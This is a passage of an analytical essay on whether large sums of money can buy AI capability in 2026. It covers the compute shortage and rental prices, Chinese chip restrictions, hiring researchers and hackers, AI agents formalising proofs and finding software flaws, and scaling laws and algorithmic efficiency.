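Listed prices are a poor guide to what $10 billion would buy, which is about what Medallion earned in seventeen months at its average rate from 2010 to 2018. Even at Nebius's on-demand rate for B300s, the money would rent about 120,000 of them for a year. By SemiAnalysis's figures, those chips would need around 250 megawatts, two and a half times the size of the 100-megawatt deals that AI developers arrange years in advance. A provider is unlikely to have that much capacity idle, so the buyer would have to wait for new data centres or outbid existing customers, and would push up the price either way.

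Orders of this size seem to have raised rents for compute already. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise in early 2026 to a few AI developers, above all Anthropic, whose annualised revenue more than tripled in about a quarter. Share traders can use the square-root rule to estimate how much their orders will move prices. There is no reason to expect that rule to hold for compute, because a handful of sellers sign a few very large contracts, usually on private terms.

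### The shortage of 2026

The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips became available.

Prices kept rising after the spring. AWS raised its GPU reservation prices by about 15 percent early in the year and by about another 20 percent in July, as Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reports. Together, these increases raised the price of a server with eight H200s from $34.61 to $47.76 an hour. Nebius raised its prices by 17 to 21 percent in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

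Estimates of the total rise in rents vary widely. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using figures from the data company Ornn, calculated that rents rose between January and October by 160 percent for H200s, 120 percent for B200s and 35 percent for H100s. udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports figures from another data company, Silicon Data, that show B200 rents rising from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August, or roughly 10 to 20 percent. The two months between August and October can't plausibly account for all of the difference. The companies may be measuring different deals. Silicon Data's chief executive told CME Group (2026) that customers had for years paid wildly different prices for identical capacity.

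Some of these sources also have a commercial interest in what they report. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells price data, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. But nobody disputes the direction of the trend, and AWS and Nebius would hardly have raised their prices repeatedly if customers had been scarce.

Paying more was often not enough to get chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Some of the largest specialist companies had stopped renting out single servers. SemiAnalysis's price history lists on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in January and as "Sold Out" from February to April. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so a sudden increase in demand uses up the available chips before the listed price rises.

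AI developers renewed their contracts for old H100s, in some cases for four more years, so those chips never came back on the market. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 percent towards the end of 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, Hindustan Times reports. A three-year minimum is expensive for a trader with a sudden windfall. Renting 74 H100s for three years at $3 an hour each would cost $5.8 million, three times what Preseen's developer had made.

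The best-known buyers also struggled to get enough compute. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in an interview that she spent a lot of time looking for "any last-minute compute available", and that the company was giving up projects because it lacked compute. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free up chips for programming and business products. Anthropic limited how much its customers could use Claude at peak hours.

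Chips are only one bottleneck. Memory prices rose sixfold in a year, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture*, and some companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as servers became more expensive. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay tight through 2027. Electricity may take even longer to secure. S&P Global Energy estimates that more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity will be needed by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers it expects manufacturers to ship. That is equivalent to more than 600 data centres of 100 megawatts each, all of which would need a grid connection.

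### Chinese buyers

China is the best available test of what money can buy when governments restrict hardware sales. The United States bans B300 sales to China. Tom's Hardware reported that in October 2026 a B300 rack sold for $2.8 million on the black market there, 4.7 times the roughly $600,000 it cost elsewhere. A server with eight H200s, which the United States licenses for sale case by case, cost over $900,000 in China, about three times the price a year earlier.

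The Chinese government also restricts supply. It has been withholding approval for large imports of H200s, and about 600,000 are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

Nvidia's reported limits on its cloud partners could prevent a Chinese firm from renting chips even when it has the money and a provider has chips available. The Financial Times, cited by Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia has told these partners worldwide to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. Existing leases can continue, but new ones must comply. A Singapore company told the newspaper that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and data centre operators that can't find them may have to withdraw capacity.

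Chinese firms have also ordered more than six million of a weaker chip that they are allowed to buy, the RTX Pro 5500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone ordered more than three million, at about $11,400 each, for a total of over $35 billion. Nvidia may be able to make only half of the six million in 2027, and its partners might receive as little as 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for. Customers may have inflated their orders because they expected to get only a fraction, so the shortfall is probably smaller than it looks. Even so, three of the richest companies in China can't count on getting a chip that is legal for Nvidia to sell and for them to buy.

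Older chips already in China are surprisingly cheap to rent. One provider offered 128 H100 servers or chips on a five-year lease at about 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) per chip-hour, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. An H200 lease of the same length cost 22.92 yuan (a little over $3) per chip-hour, according to its *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*. These are individual offers, and five-year leases usually cost less per hour than short ones, but neither price carries anything like the premium on a new B300.

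The premium may apply mainly to buying hardware rather than renting it. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* gives a single quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server. Renting the server out at 85,000 yuan a month, the highest rent for such servers around Shanghai, would take 40 months to recover that price, even with no running costs.

A Chinese company with a big budget can still be short of the AI chips it wants. Chinese companies make their own, but Tom's Hardware reports that China's total supply this year, including about a million chips made overseas, will be at most 3.5 million, while demand will be well over 5 million. Huawei should supply about 1.6 million of that total. Many Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips, partly because they have written much of their software for Nvidia's programming platform.

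### Higher prices or no sale

Scarcity may only raise the price of chips. Customers who paid enough did get them in the spring; SemiAnalysis describes customers competing to pay AWS $14 an hour for interruptible B200s, and some renters sublet part of their clusters. By October, 34 providers were advertising on-demand H100s again, though an advertisement doesn't guarantee that a chip is available. Shortages also end. SemiAnalysis's composite H100 price fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, during an earlier shortage, to $2.79 by July 2025.

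On this view, even the Chinese figures weaken the argument less than they seem to. A buyer with $10 billion who had to pay 4.7 times the normal price for everything could still buy what $2.1 billion buys elsewhere, enough to rent the compute for ten runs of 10²⁶ operations.

Sellers and governments may decide who gets compute, and some of it may be unavailable at any price. Using the black-market price of one server to estimate the cost of thousands assumes that the black market could supply them all at that price, which is very unlikely, and a fund that obeys the law can't buy there at all. A lawful buyer's credit standing matters too. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* explains that most banks will finance a new cluster only if a customer with a strong credit rating has agreed to rent it, or a company with such a rating guarantees the deal. An unknown trading fund would not qualify,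 however good its forecasts are.

Cash can make up for some of that. If a fund paid several years in advance, the provider would have little need for a bank loan, and providers have been asking even AI developers for larger advance payments. OpenAI's difficulties also support the second reading less than they first appear to, because Friar may have meant that there was too little compute at prices OpenAI was willing to pay. A buyer who cared less about profit could have bid higher.

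A lawful fund outside China that wants a few thousand chips and can wait several months can probably get them if it pays enough. A Chinese company that wants a B300 and means to obey the law can't buy one at any price. The hardest case is a fund that wants to spend $10 billion within a year, because it would need capacity that others already hold. SemiAnalysis estimates that companies get back five to ten times what they spend on using AI, so rents could rise a long way before those companies gave up their share. The AI developers that the fund would be trying to overtake hold much of the best capacity under four- or five-year contracts. The fund would have to offer them far more than the market rent, and they might still refuse.

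## What money buys in hackers and researchers

Working H100s are interchangeable, and a buyer can confirm this in an afternoon. But researchers on the same salary may differ enormously in ability, and their employer may need a year to find out. A fund that has secured its chips still has to find people who know how to use them, or something that can replace those people.

### Why skill is harder to buy than hardware

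Suppose one applicant in 20 is an excellent researcher. A buyer with no expertise interviews all the applicants and passes 90 percent of the excellent ones, but also 20 percent of the rest, because they have learned to sound right. Only about 19 percent of those who pass are excellent, so a buyer who wants five excellent researchers must hire about 26 people. An expert interviewer who passes the same share of excellent applicants but only 2 percent of the rest would need to hire about seven. A higher salary attracts more applicants of both kinds but doesn't improve the interviewer's judgement.

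The buyer could pay an expert to interview candidates, but would first have to choose the expert. Most buyers rely on reputation and pursue people whose successes are already public. Other rich employers can see the same successes, which is why a few researchers cost so much more than their colleagues.

Many of the best hackers and researchers want more than pay, such as interesting problems, colleagues they admire or an employer whose purpose they believe in. A fund that won't say what its research is for can offer them little of this.

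Money makes it possible to hire 50 people quickly, but they have to learn to work together before they become a functioning laboratory. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project can delay it further, because the existing staff must train them and everyone has more people to coordinate with. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 50 contains 1,225.

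### Laine's argument

Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI and its effects on society, argued in late 2024 that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money today. He says talent is rare and hard to recognise without having some, and the most talented people are often the least interested in money. One of his examples is Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos founded in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion. SpaceX started two years later and has been far more successful. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, who had a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

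Laine expects AI to remove these obstacles once it can do almost all paid work better or more cheaply than people can. A model may be as hard to judge as a person, but once one is known to be an outstanding researcher, everyone with enough hardware can run copies of it, whereas many employers now compete for the same outstanding person. Employers don't have to offer the copies interesting work, and competition between models keeps their price low. Capital, in which Laine includes data centres and factories as well as money, would then buy results directly. His main worry is that states and companies would have less reason to care about people. He was not writing about traders, but his account of hiring applies to them too.

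One reader disputed the SpaceX example, arguing that SpaceX has never had less money than Blue Origin, counting its investors and contracts. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about the limits of money. Another reader asked why cheap labour should favour the rich when companies with far more money and talent often lose to start-ups now. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and made its own AI chips, yet at the time it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has since caught up, so its resources did help, but they took years to do so.

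A third reply is a stronger objection to the argument from trading profits. This reader wrote that when labour becomes cheap, value moves to whatever is still scarce. If every fund can use the same top model, none gains a lead from it, and a fund's advantage depends on how many copies it can run. That depends on compute, which was in very short supply in 2026.

### Meta's hiring in 2025

A few months after Laine's essay appeared, Meta began an expensive test of what money could do under the old conditions. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers in April 2025. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recruited many of its researchers himself.

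Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. At the rental prices used earlier, $250 million would more than pay for the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

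Altman also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Within weeks, several prominent OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new laboratory. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly refused a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description. He joined Meta in October. But at least two recruits returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its wider AI division in October, and in November Yann LeCun, who had founded its AI research laboratory in 2013, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

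The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It was a large improvement on Llama 4 and came close to the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those three companies still lead at the end of the year. For Meta, this was a reasonable result only if the aim was to rejoin the leaders rather than pass them.

The effect of Meta's hiring is hard to isolate, because the company was also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. It also started with thousands of engineers, and with managers who could tell a good candidate from a bad one. Most trading funds would do worse with the same money. The exceptions are funds that already employ people who train models, like High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that financed the AI laboratory DeepSeek.

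### What security skill costs

Hackers are cheaper than star researchers, at least by public prices. Software companies pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their products. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million. It said it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 people since 2020, an average of about $44,000.

Brokers pay more for exploits (working ways to take advantage of a flaw) and resell them mainly to governments. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, advertised $5 million to $7 million for an exploit that breaks into iPhones. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertised up to $20 million in 2023. These are maximum offers, and outsiders can't tell how often brokers pay that much.

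The low end of the market consists of people who break into accounts for private clients. Karim Baratov, a Canadian, charged around $100 per email account and broke into more than 11,000. A US court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2018. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, employed others to hack on a larger scale. US prosecutors said this earned him over $4.8 million in about five years. He was sentenced to 80 months in prison in 2023.

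Even $7 million is only a thousandth of what Medallion earned in an average year from 2010 to 2018, so the law is a much bigger obstacle than price. A fund can legally pay specialists to attack its own systems, but in most countries it commits a crime if it pays them to attack anyone else's. Lawful spending on hackers therefore buys better defences, but not the stolen money and computing power that made hacking one of Bostrom's superpowers.

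A buyer willing to break the law can't easily trust the seller. The buyer wants proof that an exploit works before paying, but the seller fears that the buyer will then keep it without paying. The seller may already have sold the exploit to somebody else, and it can lose its value overnight if the software's maker fixes the flaw. Neither side can sue, and a hired criminal knows enough to blackmail the client.

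Peter Williams, an executive at a US defence contractor's hacking subsidiary, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million, while Williams had received about $1.3 million. The broker got the components cheaply only because an insider was willing to risk prison, and no buyer can count on finding such a person. A state has fewer of these problems because it can employ hackers openly and protect them from prosecution at home.

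### Renting skill from a model

If a model can do the work, its user does not need to recruit a specialist or win their loyalty. How much work a model can do depends partly on how long a task it can handle alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes such tasks half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025 on the earlier tasks. On mostly software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

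The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

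The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures greatly overstate what AI does in real jobs. He calculates from data Google and OpenAI have released on their staff's use of AI that models can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

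The disagreement is smaller at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* says that by October its agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's figure at 50 percent success is 27 hours, roughly seven to 14 times as long. Naam notes that specialists may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses to time its tasks, which could explain most of this gap. The gap is much larger at 80 percent success, which suggests that the agents' main weakness in real work is reliability.

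Reliability matters a great deal to a buyer who can't judge the work. If a model gets each step of a ten-step project right half the time, and a computer can check every step, the model can retry its failures and finish in about 20 attempts on average across all the steps. Without a check, it gets all ten steps right only about once in 1,000 projects. Even at 80 percent per step, the whole project succeeds only 11 percent of the time. These figures treat failures as random, but real failures are less so, since a model gets some steps wrong however often it tries. A buyer who lacks the expertise to pick good workers in an interview has the same problem when judging a model's work.

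### A proof of 15,000 pages

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually well, because people or machines can write them in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to verify every step. In October 2026 the start-up Axiom Math used Lean on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

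The agents did work that no employer could have hired people to do a few years ago, at any salary, because too few people knew both the mathematics and Lean. They also found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed correcting. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the most serious was a false claim in a proof from 1986. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the proof with a new theorem, which built on a theory Solomon had published in 1976. The project therefore still depended on two of the few living people who knew this part of the proof well, but as advisers on particular problems rather than full-time staff.

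Axiom did something similar in its next project, which translated a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry into Lean. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that one of the company's Lean experts at first taught the agents what good work looks like. The company says the agents later learned to judge this on their own. Nobody told each agent what to do, and many found their own tasks.

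AI teams can also form quickly. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how Anthropic had 1,000 agents formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The lead agent took ten minutes to set up a shared database for assigning tasks, posting plans and recording finished work. One agent put the chance of completing the hardest part below 1 percent. The lead agent later assigned that part to about 750 agents, who split it into 2,418 smaller tasks. The whole job took 28.7 hours. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, people had expected the formalisation to take years.

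Anthropic helped the agents by supplying 60 statements to prove, an outline of the argument and 47 results from an earlier AI formalisation that had taken 11 days. Brooks's problem with large teams is also less severe when a computer can verify each piece separately, because one agent can rely on another's result without the two communicating. A drug trial or a new business is harder to divide into pieces that can be verified separately.

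### Hacking skill for rent

In software security, too, a tester can often confirm that a reported flaw is real. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. People chose the target and reported the results, but the models let them find flaws in code that specialists had been reading for decades.

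Some of this work has become much cheaper. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 found flaws of one common type for about 17 cents each. Apple's $44,000 pays for much rarer discoveries, so the two figures are not comparable. GLM-5.2 scored only 39 percent on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, so somebody still had to sort the results. The best Claude model in the test scored 37 percent and cost far more to run.

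The same model can perform better when it is given more computing power. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared models with ten security professionals, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Five times the budget therefore let the model handle tasks more than three times as long. An employer would not get the same gain by paying one hacker five times as much.

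These tests are easier than real attacks because real companies employ people who notice intruders and respond. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, says its evidence doesn't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

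Sellers can also refuse to rent out the best models, or limit what customers do with them. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve some of their strongest security capabilities for approved users, and the US government briefly used export controls to restrict Anthropic's most capable models. Money doesn't get a buyer past such restrictions. But anyone can download and run open-weight models, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives estimates of four to seven months from the AI Security Institute and 5.7 months from Lyptus Research.

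Lyptus measured time horizons doubling every 5.7 months. At that pace, a lag of six and a half months means open models can handle tasks a little less than half as long as the best closed models can. A buyer with plenty of compute might make up some of the difference with larger budgets, if open models respond to them as GPT-5.3 Codex did. The gap may be wider in turning flaws into working exploits, the work that matters most to an attacker. Semgrep's co-founder said in July that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at this.

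The argument from trading profits assumes that money can buy both skilled people and compute. Renting AI models to do skilled work makes the first assumption easier to satisfy, but also makes it depend on the second. A fund that uses models in place of researchers needs chips to run the models as well as its experiments, so a chip shortage limits both. The fund also needs either a seller's permission to use a model or an open model that its rivals can download too.

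### Work that still needs people

Models remain weakest where nobody can check the answer quickly. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A laboratory constantly has to make similar judgments about which question is worth asking and whether an argument holds up.

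The same weakness appears inside AI companies, where people still direct the research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents' work can look complete but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A fund with no experts of its own would probably miss many of these mistakes.

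Other work needs people because it involves dealing with other people. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) contrasts benchmark tasks, which have fixed goals and clear answers, with jobs in which colleagues and customers keep changing what they want. Someone also has to sign the lease on a data centre, answer to regulators and take legal responsibility when an agent does damage.

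A fund in late 2026 would therefore still have to hire, though it might need ten excellent people instead of the hundred it once needed. Better models also make those people more productive. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was one small trial on a task with an easily measured result. But if the effect is typical, an organization that can hire a few good researchers gains more from renting the best model than a fund that has only money, and good researchers become even harder to hire.

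## How compute and research spending turn into better AI

A fund that has chips and researchers can turn them into better AI by training a larger model on more data, looking for methods that use computation more efficiently, or using more computing power each time it runs the model. The effect of larger training runs is the easiest to quantify because developers have measured it for years.

### What ten times the compute buys

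Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers measure its errors by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

The loss falls in a surprisingly regular way as training runs grow, and researchers call the formula for it a scaling law:

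*L* = *L*₀ + *aC*⁻ᵇ.

Here *C* is the number of operations in the run, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to past runs. *L*₀ is a floor, because some text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer happened to pick for a variable. Ten times the compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10⁻ᵇ. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a well-known version of the law along with a model called Chinchilla. Their version implies that *b* is about 0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 29 percent of the loss above the floor.

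The table starts from a hypothetical model with a loss of 0.9 and assumes a floor of 0.5. The rent is based on the earlier price of $3 per H100-hour, although nobody could rent $21 billion of compute without pushing that price up. The last column is e⁻ᴸ, a kind of average of the probability the model gives the right token.

| Operations | Rent | Loss | Probability of right token |
|---|---|---|---|
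| 10²⁵ | $21 million | 0.90 | 41% |
| 10²⁶ | $210 million | 0.78 | 46% |
| 10²⁷ | $2.1 billion | 0.70 | 50% |
| 10²⁸ | $21 billion | 0.64 | 53% |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one before and brings a smaller improvement. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 100 times the compute. The improvement also depends heavily on the floor. If the floor were 0.7, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would lower the loss only to 0.84.

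Nobody knows where the floor is. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects progress in the loss to slow near the floor, but each small improvement there to bring a larger leap in ability. So even as further spending lowers the loss by less, it could add as much usefulness as before, or more. He adds that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so a buyer who can forecast the loss that $210 million will buy still can't forecast what the model will be able to do.

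Benchmark scores are closer to what a buyer cares about. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how the index rises with training compute, and the estimate works out at about 15 points for every tenfold increase. That is roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher.

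That comparison is approximate, because points on the index are not equal units of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

### Better methods as extra compute

A developer can also get a better model from the same number of operations by improving its methods. Researchers multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If new methods reach the old result with a quarter of the operations, efficiency has risen by a factor of 4, and a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations achieves what used to take 10²⁶. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, described such "compute multipliers" to investors in the same way before the company's share sale, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico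 de su salida a* (2026). He added that they accumulate. For example, two improvements that raise efficiency by factors of 2 and 3 together raise it by a factor of 6, if they don't interfere with each other.

Estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to tenfold or more. An often-cited 2024 estimate for pretraining was threefold. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says tenfold or more is possible, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

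The uncertainty is so large because nobody outside the laboratories observes efficiency directly. Researchers estimate how much compute went into each model, work out how much improvement that compute explains, and credit the rest to better methods, so any error in the compute figures carries over to the efficiency figures. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. If he is right, they have probably credited compute with gains that came from better methods.

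Even on the lower estimates, a fund that can buy chips but not knowledge would have to spend far more than a rival with the latest methods. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a fund using two-year-old ones needs 36 times as much compute, so matching the rival's $210 million run would cost it $7.6 billion. If they become three times as efficient each year, it would need nine times as much compute, which would cost $1.9 billion.

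Some of this knowledge may be for sale, though. Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year by paying experts to write examples and marking schemes for AI training. The industry advertises for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, or lawyers who can draft realistic reviews of mergers. Patel writes that each skill needs at least hundreds of these experts. A fund could hire the same suppliers, but it would need to know which data to ask for.

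Small buyers may also benefit less from new methods than large ones. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern in pretraining, with efficiency growing by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Multiplying compute by a single efficiency figure is therefore a simplification that overstates what anyone with a small budget can achieve.

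### Spending after pretraining

After pretraining, developers also spend money on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss does not capture this stage at all. He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers use the loss to agree on limits.

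IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in the loss. If Anthropic's version has roughly the same scale as the original, a gain that size would otherwise have taken about 30 times the pretraining compute.

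Part of that gain came from spending more when the model runs. Models like o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every extra token costs money. A user can also run the model many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a computer can recognise a correct solution. Ten independent attempts would then produce at least one correct solution 65 percent of the time, and 44 attempts would do so 99 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, but a larger token budget let GPT-5.3 Codex handle much longer hacking tasks in the test described earlier.

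Buyers can sometimes choose between a better model and more work from the one they have. Cunningham and colleagues use a formula that counts a better model as a larger number of workers. With values from a 2023 study, a model trained with ten times the compute does the work of 9 to 90 copies of the old one. They warn that the values are out of date and combine results from different tasks, so the range is only a rough guide.

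Whether to spend more on training a model or on running it depends on how often the buyer will use it. Suppose a task costs $1 with the current model. A buyer could get a better answer either by spending $10 on each task or by spending another $189 million on training and still paying $1 per task. The training pays for itself after 21 million tasks. A company with millions of customers reaches that number easily, while a fund that wants answers to a few thousand difficult research questions should spend more on running the model.

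AI laboratories have begun to spend heavily on running models for their own research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not say how large the share was.

### Where the recent gains came from

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. McCandlish says some models used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

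The prediction losses of OpenAI's models fit Kaplan's account up to the end of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was a far better model, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and likewise attributes this to reasoning models.

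Pretraining began to contribute again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year but has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

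In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason. These findings support Kaplan's statement, and METR takes no payment from Anthropic for such work, though Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

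Researchers still need compute to find better algorithms. They try an idea on a small model, then on a larger one, and abandon most of what they try. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, broadly defined as training that did not directly produce a public model. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

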